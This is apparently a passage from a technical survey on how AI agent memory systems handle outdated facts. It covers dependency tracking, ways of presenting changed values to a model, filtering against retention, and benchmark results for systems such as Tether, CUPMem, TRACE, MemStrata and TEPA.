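|---|---|---|
| In the same session as the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
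| In an earlier session | 84.0% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The 22.1% figure comes from few histories and is imprecise, but the cause is clearly missing links between objects and the failure. The agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects that had a missing link, compared with 1 of the 370 whose links were all present. For dependencies stated earlier, the model recorded all 274 links when search had retrieved the relevant note, and none of the 52 when it hadn't.

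A developer can avoid some of these gaps by having software record the inputs. For example, a script that calculates the annual total from two stored records can save their identifiers with the result, so the model doesn't have to work out later where the $4,800 came from.

Weaker models also miss links and failures. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote the records and acted on them, Tether's rate rose to 30.1%, compared with 77.6% for plain facts. It left out 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, while GPT-6 Luna left out 1.7%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Tether published only 0.6%, so the method doesn't require one particular model.

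FALLOUT's objects are invented, but Wang and colleagues also replayed 24 real security advisories for Go libraries, using the libraries' real dependency files. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked the agent to recheck the affected versions, the agent published 62% of the failing dependents with a plain-fact memory and none with Tether. When the user mentioned the advisory in passing, the agent usually missed the failure with either memory. With Tether it still published none of the dependents, but only because the store also contained a newer, repaired version, which triggered a withdrawal rule. Without that rule, it would have published 54%.

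### How much to withdraw

A developer who doesn't trust the links could clear every verdict after any failure. On the main FALLOUT test, this was as safe as Tether, with both at 0.3%, but it needed 32% more checks because the agent had to recheck almost every unaffected object. On the histories where users stated dependencies separately, clearing everything was safer than Tether. The agent published none of the 451 failing dependents, but it made 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 for Tether.

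FALLOUT probably makes this alternative look like less work than it would be in practice, because its failures occur late and close together. In a store of prices that change every day, clearing everything would amount to checking everything. The alternative makes more sense where changes are rare and a mistake would have serious consequences.

When the agent withdrew only its verdicts on objects mentioned alongside the failed one, it caught nearly all failures one link away but still published about half of the failing objects farther away.

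Even a correct link doesn't always justify withdrawing a conclusion, because the conclusion may have other support. If the team has a signed contract fixing its price at $40 until next March, the $4,800 total is still correct even though the list price has risen. FALLOUT excludes such cases by requiring everything an object depends on to pass.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a system that updates conclusions when the facts behind them change. For each possible link between a fact and a conclusion, a language model judges whether the conclusion would still hold if the fact were no longer valid. When the fact changes, the system withdraws the conclusion only if it depended on that fact and no other support remains. If the fact merely contributed to the conclusion, the system marks the conclusion as uncertain.

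On 50 cases written for the study, StateGraph's rate of wrongful withdrawal was 5.2%. Marking everything reachable through the links as outdated raised it to 25.0%. The links were far from complete or accurate, with an F1 score of 61.7% against the correct set. The cases are few, and the records don't show how many times the researchers ran each test, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

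Wrongly withdrawing a conclusion does less harm in Tether because the agent can check the object again. It matters more when nobody can repeat the original check, for example if the conclusion came from a conversation with someone who has left the company.

Following links correctly can also improve the answers very little. In a test of *PACMI* with links supplied by hand, switching off the step that follows them raised the number of wrong answers only from 3 to 11 out of 300 (p = 0.057). Each case had six old notes, and the model's context usually included the new evidence and most of the notes it affected. In FALLOUT, where the failure was often outside the context, the links made a large difference. Links are therefore likely to matter more as a store grows.

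### When nobody states the link

Tether needs dependencies to be stated in a record or by a user, but people leave many of them unstated. For example, a user who mentions cycling to work is unlikely to add that it requires two healthy legs. STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues that includes the cyclist with the broken leg, tests whether models can infer such dependencies.

It contains 400 expert-checked scenarios, with up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. Each scenario comes with three questions. One asks directly whether the old belief still holds, another assumes that it does, and the third sets a task that the model can do well only by acting on the change. The new information either concerns the same attribute as the old belief, as a new home address does, or affects the belief indirectly, as the broken leg does.

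The three middle columns below cover only indirect changes, while the last averages the results for both kinds.

| Model or system | Recognises the outdated belief | Rejects a question that assumes it | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

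Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model without a separate memory system. Even for direct changes, it recognised 92% of the outdated beliefs but acted on only 71% of the changes. A model can therefore correctly say that a woman can't cycle at the moment and still suggest a cycling route when asked to help plan her morning.

Retrieving the new information wasn't enough either. When LightMem, one of the memory systems tested, had to act on a change, it retrieved the new evidence in 67.8% of cases but still failed in 78.6% of those. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the corresponding old entries but judged that only 3.3% of them needed an update.

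Chao and colleagues' method, CUPMem, looks for affected notes as soon as new information arrives. It sorts notes by area of life, such as health or travel. When something changes, it searches the area directly involved and any others that a language model identifies as possibly affected. The model then keeps each note, replaces it, or marks it as outdated or unknown. Later answers can use only the notes that remain valid.

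CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising outdated beliefs and rejecting questions that assumed them. CUPMem was less successful at acting on changes, where it scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, it used a much weaker model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CUPMem itself.

Another approach is to check old notes only when an agent is about to use them. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first looks for events that might undermine a note, then asks a model to judge each pair of event and note. The paper adapts STALE's indirect changes to a setting in which an agent leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the shared plans. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with its old memory and the updates, and 88.8% when TRACE checked which old notes were still usable. The other two models also improved,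 Qwen3.5-122B from about 28% to 52% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from about 22% to 54%. Because the setting differs, these scores aren't directly comparable with STALE's original ones.

On a smaller set of cases run with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%, but CUPMem used about four times as many tokens. Searching for every possible consequence when a change arrives seems to work better than waiting until an agent needs its notes. For prices and package versions, recording in advance which conclusions depend on a value avoids much of that search.

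### Copies and summaries of the old value

An agent can also duplicate an outdated fact. For example, it may retrieve a note, mention it in a reply, and save a summary of the conversation that repeats the fact. The store then holds the same claim twice, and the two entries can look like independent evidence. If the agent later corrects the original note, the summary still contains the old value.

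*Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that repeatedly read an old claim with agents that also saved new versions of it. Reading alone hardly changed the claim's share of search results, but saving new versions raised it sharply. After a correction, the saved copies kept appearing through 30 further searches.

Their remedy labels every copy with its original source. Search can then return only one note from each source, and a verified correction rules out every copy from that source. Across 190 questions and four memory systems, accuracy with DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. The method also checked the final answers against the correction, so grouping the copies accounts for only part of that gain.

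Summaries of code have a similar problem. Suppose an agent reads a function and notes that it gives a discount on orders above $100, and a developer then changes the limit to $150. The summary is now wrong, and the agent can't detect the change by rereading the summary. Yadav tested this on 40 invented cases in *When Old Facts Return*. Half changed a threshold like this one, and the rest changed an arithmetic operation, such as addition to subtraction.

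| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The outdated summary | 0% |
| The current source code | 97.5% |
| The current code, the old summary and a warning | 100% |

The last two rows differ by a single answer, which is weak evidence about the value of a warning. The large gain came from giving the model the current code, which is unsurprising because the old summary didn't contain the right answer. The cases also came from a few templates, and the test supplied the correct code, so it didn't measure whether a system can notice that the code has changed.

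An agent can easily detect a change when a summary describes one file. It can save a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and use it like a web page's ETag, rereading the file if the hash has changed. This can miss a change in a function's behavior when the function relies on code in another file, because its own file can stay the same. The summary's record should therefore include the hashes of those other files too. Analysing the files may not reveal every dependency, however, because some programs choose which code to run only while they are running.

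## What to show the model after a value has changed

An agent can quote the wrong price even when its store is correct. On 20 June the system made $50 the current price and closed the $40 record, but the model answers from the text that the software copies into its context, not directly from the store. If that text includes "Plan P costs $40 a month", the model may repeat the old price. Chao and colleagues also found that models can recognise a belief as outdated and still act on it.

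### Four ways to present one price

Suppose someone asks on 21 June what plan P costs now. The software could give the model any of these texts.

| Presentation | Text in the context |
|---|---|
| Both values, undated | "Plan P costs $40 a month. Plan P costs $50 a month." |
| Both values, dated | "3 March: plan P costs $40 a month. 20 June: plan P costs $50 a month." |
| Current value only | "Plan P costs $50 a month." |
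| Current value with history | "The price of plan P was $40 a month; it is now $50 a month." |

The undated pair doesn't show which price is current, so the model has to guess or decline to answer, as Yadav points out.

Murshed tested the first three presentations on StaleBench's 468 test facts, using years as dates. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Context | Qwen2.5 14B, undated | GLM-4.6, undated | Qwen2.5 14B, dated | GLM-4.6, dated |
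|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Outdated value, then current value | 85.0% | 63.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Current value, then outdated value | 31.4% | 59.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |

With no context at all, the models answered only 8.8% and 24.4% correctly, so they mostly relied on the text.

Without dates, one outdated statement lowered Qwen2.5's score by 14 points when it came before the current one and by 68 when it came after, because the model tended to answer with whichever value came last. GLM-4.6's score fell by 35 to 40 points in either order, so putting the current value last is not a reliable fix. Other models may have the opposite tendency. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that, in every one, earlier values interfered more with recalling later ones than the reverse. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave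 no sign of uncertainty.

Adding dates raised accuracy above 92% in every mixed context. It slightly lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy when the context contained only the current value, perhaps because an old date on a single statement makes it less clear that the value still holds.

Yadav tested the fourth presentation on the 130 software changes described earlier. The model answered 95.4% of questions correctly when it saw only the current value, but 84.6% when the context included the history in the form "was A; is now B". Answers that gave the old value without the new one rose from 1 (0.8%) to 19 (14.6%), even though this wording makes clear which value is current. The test was a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, so a current model might well do better. Still, there is little reason to include the history when the question doesn't need it.

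Yadav recommends separate modes for current and historical questions. The software would supply only the $50 price for "What does plan P cost?" and the March record for "What did it cost in March?" "Why did my bill go up?" needs both prices. If the software can't classify the question, it can show both values with dates and instruct the model, as *Memory Tax* (2026) does, to trust the most recent memory unless the question is about an earlier time.

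### Better search results, worse answers

In StaleBench's main reader experiment, Murshed gave the same two models the top five results from several search methods, best match first. An answer counted as correct only if it named the current value and no outdated one. All statements used full names. "Name lookup" is the method described earlier, which lists the statements about the question's subject, newest first.

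| Method | Current version first | Both versions in the top five | Qwen2.5, undated | GLM-4.6, undated | Qwen2.5, dated | GLM-4.6, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Similarity search, reranked by date | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Overwriting by similarity threshold | 85.9% | 13.7% | 87.4% | 87.2% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
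| Overwriting by exact name | 97.2% | 0% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| Name lookup, keeping every version | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% | 68.4% | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| Name lookup with overwriting | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Overwriting with a perfect matcher | 97.9% | 0% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.4% |

To rerank by date, the software takes the two statements most similar to the question and puts the newer one first. This raised the share of questions with the current version ranked first from 46.4% to 92.5%. But GLM-4.6's accuracy rose by only 6.6 points, and Qwen2.5's fell from 55.8% to 32.9%.

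Reranking reorders the five statements without removing any. It moves the current value to the top of the list, which leaves outdated values closer to the end, and Qwen2.5 tends to take its answer from there. When Murshed reversed the list for Qwen2.5, accuracy with reranking rose to 70.3%, compared with 56.4% for plain similarity search. Reranking therefore lowered accuracy by 22.9 points or raised it by 13.9, depending on the order of the list. When the system had overwritten old values by exact name, reversing the list changed no answers, because the list held only one statement about each fact.

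Reranking also works less well for facts that change often. It put the current version first for 96.7% of facts with two versions but only 53.3% of those with three or more, because the current version may not be among the two statements it compares. Overwriting by exact name scored 95.6% on facts with three or more versions.

Comparing the two name-lookup methods isolates the effect of the results below the first. Both methods put the same statement first for all 468 questions, so a developer who checked only the first result would have rated them equal, but only one removed the older versions. Without dates, Qwen2.5 answered 98.3% of questions correctly when the older versions were removed and 32.7% when they remained, a difference of 65.6 points. For GLM-4.6 the difference was 29.5 points. Almost all of Qwen2.5's extra errors were stale answers, while more than a third of GLM-4.6's named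 both values.

Removing old versions also makes room for statements about other facts, so this comparison reflects changes to the whole context, not just the removal of outdated values. In the simpler two-statement test, adding one outdated statement lowered both models' accuracy, which supports the same conclusion.

#### Filtering the context without deleting anything

The software can remove old values from the context while leaving them in the store. Murshed tried this with the results that Mem0 0.1.118 returned for 150 questions. Moving every memory about the right subject to the top lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 72.0% to 57.3%, because the list then held more versions of the same fact. Keeping only the newest memory about each subject raised it to 90.0%. With Mem0 2.0.11, which never updates a memory, keeping only the newest raised accuracy from 62.7% to 99.3%.

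These gains are probably larger than a real agent would get, because the newest statement in this test was always correct and each subject had essentially one fact. A real agent would need to keep the newest value for each fact key, not for each subject.

Much like MemStrata, *All-Mem* (2026) and *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) maintain this separation by linking a replaced note to its successor and keeping the original as history.

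### When dates are enough

When the context included dates, the 65.6-point difference for Qwen2.5 disappeared and the 29.5-point difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 1.5 points. Showing dates is therefore a low-effort alternative to removal, but the dates have to be available and refer to the right event.

An agent's notes can have several dates, and the date the agent fetched a copy can mislead the model. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave five open models an older and a newer version of the same Wikipedia page. Each version carried its true revision date and a collection date, presented as the day someone downloaded it. The models had to give the fact as it stood on a particular day.

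In one test on 497 pages, the researchers labelled two versions of each page with collection dates one day apart. Accuracy was 29.0 to 39.6 points lower when the older version had the later collection date than when the newer one did, although the text and revision dates were the same. In a similar test on 595 pages, which used the day after the question's date as a collection date, accuracy fell by 37.6 to 51.4 points. Telling the models not to choose by collection date hardly helped, and accuracy still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points on a smaller set of 128 pages.

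Newer commercial models seem much less vulnerable. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 showed only small effects on the Wikipedia pages. But if an agent reopens the March price list the day after its latest price lookup, it could easily recreate the arrangement that misled the open models. The context should therefore show the date when the source gave each price and omit the date when the agent fetched the copy.

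Some systems, including both versions of Mem0 that Murshed tested, don't return the date a value became valid. A developer can work around this by putting the date in the stored sentence, as in "On 20 June plan P cost $50 a month."

The model also has to use the information about order. Poikarayil and colleagues found that one model often didn't, even when the prompt explained which statements were newer. Removing old values is safer with such a model, when dates are missing or unreliable but the system knows which value replaced which, or when a fact changes so often that old versions could fill the context. Showing dates is safer when notes arrive out of order.

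### Correcting text that can't be removed

Sometimes the old value is in a document that the model needs for another reason, such as a long contract that mentions the $40 price. The software can then add a correction, and the correction's wording can matter a lot.

Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a 6,000-token text with one outdated fact and a one-sentence correction. Each question required the model to combine two facts. Shepard kept only the 228 questions that the model answered correctly from a corrected text and incorrectly from the old one. The examples below adapt the tested forms to plan P.

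| Form of the correction | Example | Questions on which the model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the style of the document | "After the June review, plan P's monthly price became $50." | About 34% |
| Bare fact | "Plan P costs $50 a month." | 44.4% |
| Labelled value | "Verified current value: $50." | 10.6% |
| Question and labelled answer | "What does plan P cost per month? Verified current answer: $50." | 92.4% |

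The label "verified" barely helped on its own. Repeating the question made corrections far more effective, including false ones. When Shepard paired the question with a wrong value, the model adopted that value 87.7% of the time and never gave the true answer.

The software can write such a correction when the question arrives, because it then knows the question's exact wording. It should take the value from a matched record rather than from text on a web page, since anyone who controls that text could control the answer. If a matching error attached plan P's price to a question about plan Q, the model would probably repeat the wrong price. Shepard's main results come from one small model, so a developer should test the wording on the model they use.

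### The case against removal

Removing an old value helps only if the system has identified the right one, and even then the model may still not answer correctly. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested this on facts that had been revised in an agent's memory. Without links between old and new versions, Qwen3-8B gave the current value 33.3% of the time. That rose to 79.3% with links the system created itself and 86.0% with perfect links. In the same setup, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70.0% to 59.3% with perfect links, even though it gave no outdated values.

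*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (Vinayaka, 2026) measured how accurately a system must judge whether facts are current before it should filter any out. The November study used invented conversations, with 9 to 11 stored facts for each question. Some facts were irrelevant, and others had changed, expired, or changed and then reverted. The software labelled each fact as current or as one of several non-current types. With filtering, it dropped the facts labelled superseded or expired, while with plain retention it gave the model all the facts without labels.

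With perfect labels, filtering raised accuracy by 18.6 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and by 23.0 points for a larger Claude Sonnet model. Vinayaka then replaced a growing share of the labels with random wrong ones. At the highest error rate, with about half the labels corrupted, filtering lowered accuracy by 17.6 to 18.1 points. Adding the same headings and bullet points without dropping any facts made no clear difference, so the gain came from dropping facts rather than the formatting.

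Filtering stopped helping when label accuracy fell to about 76% for GPT-4o-mini, 67% for Haiku and 69% for Sonnet. Accuracy above these figures doesn't guarantee a benefit, because some errors matter more than others. A set of fixed rules labelled 81.2% of facts correctly, yet filtering with those labels didn't help GPT-4o-mini. The rules often failed when a value changed and later changed back, because they treated the repeated statement as a duplicate of the first one.

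#### Dropping a current fact and keeping an old one

If the software wrongly drops the current price of $50, the model has only the old $40 and can't find the right price. The model may still choose correctly when the software mistakenly keeps the $40 alongside the $50. Vinayaka tested the two errors separately on 150 questions with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how much filtering gained or lost compared with plain retention.

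| Error rate | Only wrongly kept old facts | Only wrongly dropped current facts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +18.0 points | +4.7 points |
| 40% | +10.7 points | −3.3 points |

Wrongly dropping current facts cost 13 to 14 points more at both rates, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

In a test with numbered facts, filtering lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on questions that required two facts from 9% to 4%. The model had put different kinds of facts in one group, as happens when a fact key is too coarse, and the software wrongly dropped all but the newest. Vinayaka then had the model split each question into parts and collect facts for each part separately. With this change, filtering raised accuracy from 14% to 28%, but Vinayaka had refined the prompt on these same questions. On 100 new questions, filtering gained only 3 points, which could be due to chance.

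#### Labels can mislead too

To try to avoid false drops, a developer could keep every fact and label the old ones. Vinayaka tested this on 204 questions with GPT-4o-mini, which answered 62.3% correctly under plain retention, the baseline for the gains and losses below.

| Correct labels | Questions whose current fact filtering dropped | Filtering | Labels without deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18.1 points | +15.7 points |
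| 89.4% | 5.4% | +10.8 points | +9.3 points |
| 83.2% | 9.3% | +7.4 points | +5.4 points |
| 73.7% | 16.7% | +1.5 points | −2.0 points |
| 61.2% | 25.5% | −9.8 points | −11.8 points |
| 54.7% | 27.9% | −12.3 points | −11.8 points |

Labels did about as much harm as deletion when many of them were wrong. The model still had the current fact in its context, but a label such as "superseded" marked it as something to disregard. If the software labelled the current value, $50, as superseded and the old value, $40, as current, a model that followed the labels would answer $40.

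The last row also shows how much the results depend on which labels happen to be wrong. Filtering lost 12.3 points here but 18.1 points in the earlier run with the same model and error rate.

### Choosing between filtering and plain retention

Vinayaka proposes a simple rule for making the choice:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones the agent will receive. This is the calibration set.
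2. Have the model answer each question twice, once with filtering and once with plain retention.
3. Use filtering only if it gives more correct answers. In a tie, keep everything.

To test the rule, Vinayaka split the 204 questions into calibration and test halves with the same mix of situations, and applied the rule separately at each of the six error rates. The rule led to filtering at the three lowest rates and plain retention at the three highest.

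| Policy | Correct answers across all six error rates |
|---|---|
| Always plain retention | 56.9% |
| Always labels without deletion | 58.3% |
| Always filtering | 64.1% |
| Calibration rule | 65.5% |
| Best choice at each error rate, using the test answers | 66.2% |

The rule beat constant filtering by only 1.4 points, about 9 answers out of 612. It helped most at high error rates, where constant filtering did worse than plain retention.

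Two of the six decisions depended on a single calibration question. In one case the rule selected filtering, which was 13.7 points better on the test half. In the other it selected plain retention, although filtering was 3.9 points better. A calibration set of 102 questions is therefore too small to settle close cases reliably. The errors were also random and artificial, so a developer should run the test with labels from their own system and repeat it when the model or matching method changes.

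If a developer can't run such a test, Vinayaka recommends plain retention without labels. Murshed's results suggest adding reliable dates, because models often chose the wrong value from an undated pair. Leaving plan P's $40 price out of the context makes sense when the price tool has returned $50 under the same fact key. If the only evidence of a conflict is a language model's judgment about two free-text notes, showing both with their dates is safer.

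## Testing whether the checks reduce hallucination

A developer can compare filtering with plain retention to see which gives more correct answers, but must also examine the wrong answers to see whether a check reduces hallucination. A check could replace a stale "$40" with the correct "$50", an abstention, or an invented "$35", and a plain accuracy score counts the last two as equally wrong.

### A test procedure

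1. For each fact that changes, write an old and a new statement that are identical except for the value, such as "Plan P costs $40 a month" and "Plan P costs $50 a month".
2. Add facts that never change, and some questions about facts that the store doesn't contain.
3. Save the statements in time order, then ask for the current values. Do this with the check, with no memory, with plain retrieval, with plain retrieval that shows dates, and with a perfect checker that uses the answer key to retire exactly the outdated values.
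4. Ask every question twice, once allowing the agent to say that it doesn't know and once requiring an answer.
5. Give each answer exactly one label: current, stale, miss, abstention, both values or fabrication.
6. Count false drops by looking for current values that the check removed from the store or the context.
7. Give the agent tasks as well as questions, such as ordering ten seats of plan P within a budget, and inspect the order it places.

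The second-step questions with no stored answer test fabrication most directly, because any specific price the agent gives for them cannot have come from its notes.

### What goes wrong when a step is missing

If the old statement contains a hint such as "deprecated", a model can pick the current value without help from the memory system. When Yadav removed the label "OUTDATED" from an earlier test, accuracy fell by 14 points for retrieval with a reranking model, but by only 4 points for MemStrata.

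Identical wording also has a drawback, because it makes matching easy. Murshed found that when StaleBench's statements used full names, a trivial rule that keeps every statement containing the subject's name and picks the newest ranked the current version first 99.6% of the time. With shortened names, the best rule of this kind scored 63.0%. A developer should therefore repeat the test with short names, free prose and old values that arrive late.

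A check can reduce hallucinations but raise the hallucination rate if the rate is calculated as a share of wrong answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare agents, defines the rate as the share of wrong answers that aren't refusals. Suppose a system gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, 20 of them by refusing to answer, so its rate is 50%. A check then reduces the wrong answers to 10, of which 2 are refusals. The rate rises to 80%, although the number of hallucinations has fallen from 20 to 8. Dividing by all 100 questions avoids this problem.

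A developer needs a no-memory comparison to tell whether the memory is doing harm. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four small Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a meeting room. The prompt always contained the correct room, presented as the result of an authoritative calendar tool. With no stored note, every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, also ignored a plain outdated note. But when the researchers made the note look more current than the tool result, the model chose the outdated room every time. Removing the note would have raised its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

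The same study shows why a test should score actions and vary the dates. Dating the outdated note one day later than the tool result was enough to produce most of the harm, and it affected the larger models more than the smallest. When software chose the correct value before the model saw the context, all four models scored close to 100%. The tool result was fixed text in the prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would call the tool.

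An evaluation that leaves out dated retrieval can credit a check with a gain that showing the dates would also have produced. The perfect checker shows how much improvement is still possible. If it scores 98% and the real check scores 97%, better matching can add very little.

A test needs stable facts as well as changed ones to reveal false drops. Shi and colleagues added their A-TMA system to Graphiti and asked 400 questions about changed facts and 400 about stable ones. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 72.0% on the changed facts but fell from 56.8% to 55.0% on the stable ones, a loss of about seven answers. The gain outweighs the loss if facts change often, but in a store where 95% of the facts are stable, the same rates would lower overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

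Search scores can't replace answer scores either. Murshed compared pairs of memory methods on how often they ranked the current version first and how many questions a model then answered correctly. The two measures favored different methods in 13 of 42 comparisons. Counting how often the old and new versions appeared together put the methods in the wrong order in only 2, but a system can improve that count by deleting the correct value. Scoring the store, the search results and the answers separately is safest.

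### MemStrata on changing facts

Yadav's test of MemStrata follows several of these steps. It uses 90 pairs of statements about software, and the two statements in each pair differ in only one value. MemStrata receives all the old statements and then the new ones. Plain retrieval stores everything and searches by embedding similarity. The next table shows the share of correct answers.

| Kind of change | Cases | Plain retrieval, may abstain | MemStrata, may abstain | Plain retrieval, must answer | MemStrata, must answer |
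|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code details | 30 | 43% | 100% | 63% | 93% |
| Settings | 20 | 25% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Package versions | 20 | 20% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Software interfaces | 20 | 40% | 95% | 65% | 95% |

Adding a language model to rerank the search results raised plain retrieval's score only on the first set, from 43% to 47%.

Much of the gap in the "may abstain" columns comes from plain retrieval declining to answer. It attempted only 6 of the 20 questions about settings and 8 of the 20 about versions. When it had to answer, its accuracy on versions rose from 20% to 85%, probably because the model guessed that the higher version number was the newer one. An agent can't rely on that guess for prices, which can go down as well as up.

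The share of stale answers changed in the opposite direction.

| Kind of change | Plain retrieval, may abstain | MemStrata, may abstain | Plain retrieval, must answer | MemStrata, must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function names and other code details | 10% | 3% | 40% | 3% |
| Settings | 5% | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| Package versions | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Software interfaces | 30% | 0% | 35% | 0% |

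When an answer was required for all 90 questions, plain retrieval gave 29 stale answers and MemStrata gave one. If Yadav had tested only the condition that allowed abstention, plain retrieval would have given 11 stale answers and looked much safer than it is for an agent that has to act.

MemStrata gave no improvement on facts that didn't change. It correctly answered 82% of 50 questions about a software project, compared with 86% for plain retrieval, and both scored 30% on 30 questions about a long conversation. This is reasonable for a freshness check, because these stores contained no outdated facts to replace.

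#### Which part of MemStrata makes the difference

Yadav also tested versions of the system with one part changed. Without the rule that retires old values, average accuracy on changing facts fell from 99% to 33%, almost the same as plain retrieval's 32%. The rule therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain.

A version that merged similar facts to save space was still 80–100% accurate on changing facts, but its accuracy fell to 62% on the unchanging project facts and 13% on the conversation. Testing only changing facts would not have revealed this drop, which occurred because the merged notes had lost details needed to answer the questions.

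Another version replaced the rule with a similarity score and a language model's judgment. When abstention was allowed, it gave more correct answers than plain retrieval (52 versus 30) but also more stale ones (39 versus 11). Adding a model to check the relevance of each search result increased retrieval time from about 2 seconds to about 16 and brought no consistent improvement.

#### Whether MemStrata also reduces fabrication

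Yadav used a separate language model to judge whether each answer contained fabricated information. With abstention allowed, it found fabrication in 8 of plain retrieval's 55 attempted answers and 4 of MemStrata's 90. When the model had to answer, the average rate across the four sets was about 65% for plain retrieval and 15% for MemStrata. With abstention allowed, removing the rule that retires old values raised MemStrata's average from 4% to 25%. Yadav attributes the increase to the model inventing an answer when it sees two values and can't tell which is current.

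The judge is probably unreliable, which weakens these figures as evidence that a freshness check reduces fabrication. On the settings questions that required an answer, the tests counted 65% of plain retrieval's answers as correct and 95% as fabricated, so at least 60% were counted as both. They counted all of MemStrata's answers to the same questions as correct and 30% as fabricated. The judge may have flagged extra details in otherwise correct answers or made mistakes. It was a 3-billion-parameter model, and nobody appears to have checked its labels by hand.

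Murshed's results also make Yadav's explanation less likely to hold in general. When Qwen2.5 was given old and new values together in Murshed's tests, almost all of its extra errors were stale answers rather than fabrications. In Yadav's test, both systems fabricated about 5% of the answers they attempted on project facts that did not change.

#### Limits of the MemStrata test

The main test cases suit MemStrata's rule because each statement follows a template with one changing value. On the free-prose cases, where extraction often failed, MemStrata scored 62% and retrieval with reranking scored 74%. Yadav left these cases out of the main results because they mostly tested extraction. But users write in free prose, so an agent that learns facts from conversation may have the same extraction failures.

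The answering model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, is small and old, and a current model would probably use the search results better. Yadav runs the company behind MemStrata, so an independent replication would be valuable.

The MemStrata evaluation's most important omission is a comparison with dated retrieval. MemStrata could use the order in which statements arrived, while the model reading plain search results had no dates. In Murshed's test, showing dates was enough to raise accuracy with plain similarity search to about 96%. MemStrata's advantage might be much smaller against dated retrieval, so Yadav's claim that retrieval can't match it "by construction" holds only for retrieval without information about time.

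### What zero errors in 20 cases can show

MemStrata gave no stale answers on the 20 settings questions, but its true error rate on similar questions could still be well above zero. If each answer has the same probability p of being stale, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no stale answers in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% one-sided confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

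p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A system that gives a stale answer 13.9% of the time would pass a 20-case test without an error about 5% of the time.

| Cases with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Pooling all four sets gives one stale answer in 90 and an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of stale answers. Pooling assumes that the four kinds of change are equally difficult. The limit applies only to cases like those in the test, so it doesn't cover free prose, late reports or shortened names.

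Small samples can still show a large difference. On seven of the settings questions, plain retrieval gave a stale answer and MemStrata didn't, and the reverse never happened. If the two systems were equally good, a split this one-sided would occur about 1.6% of the time. On the version questions the split was three to none, which would occur 25% of the time, so those questions alone don't show that MemStrata is better. Patel's six-question gain from training is uncertain for the same reason.

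### When memory does worse than no memory

An agent sometimes learns that a fact has changed only because its actions start to fail. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested a memory for this situation. For example, an agent might learn that tool A processes a company's data files. The company then switches to a system that accepts only tool B, but doesn't tell the agent.

TEPA stores each lesson under a key, with counts of the times it worked (s) and failed (f). It estimates the chance that the lesson still holds as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). The system retires a lesson if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 34% after at least three outcomes. The second condition matters for well-established lessons, because one with ten successes would need 25 failures to meet the first.

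The main test had 50 runs of 160 tasks. In each run, the correct tool stayed the same at first, then reversed, then changed back. The table shows how often each method succeeded during the reversal, both in a simple simulation and in a version that processed real files.

| Memory | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Append-only (keeps everything) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
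| Last write wins | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Clear the memory after a failure | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because the agent kept following a lesson that no longer worked. TEPA's remaining failures mostly came in the first few tasks after the reversal, before it had enough evidence to retire the old lesson. When the researchers switched off retirement, TEPA's success rate in the simulation fell to 21.1%.

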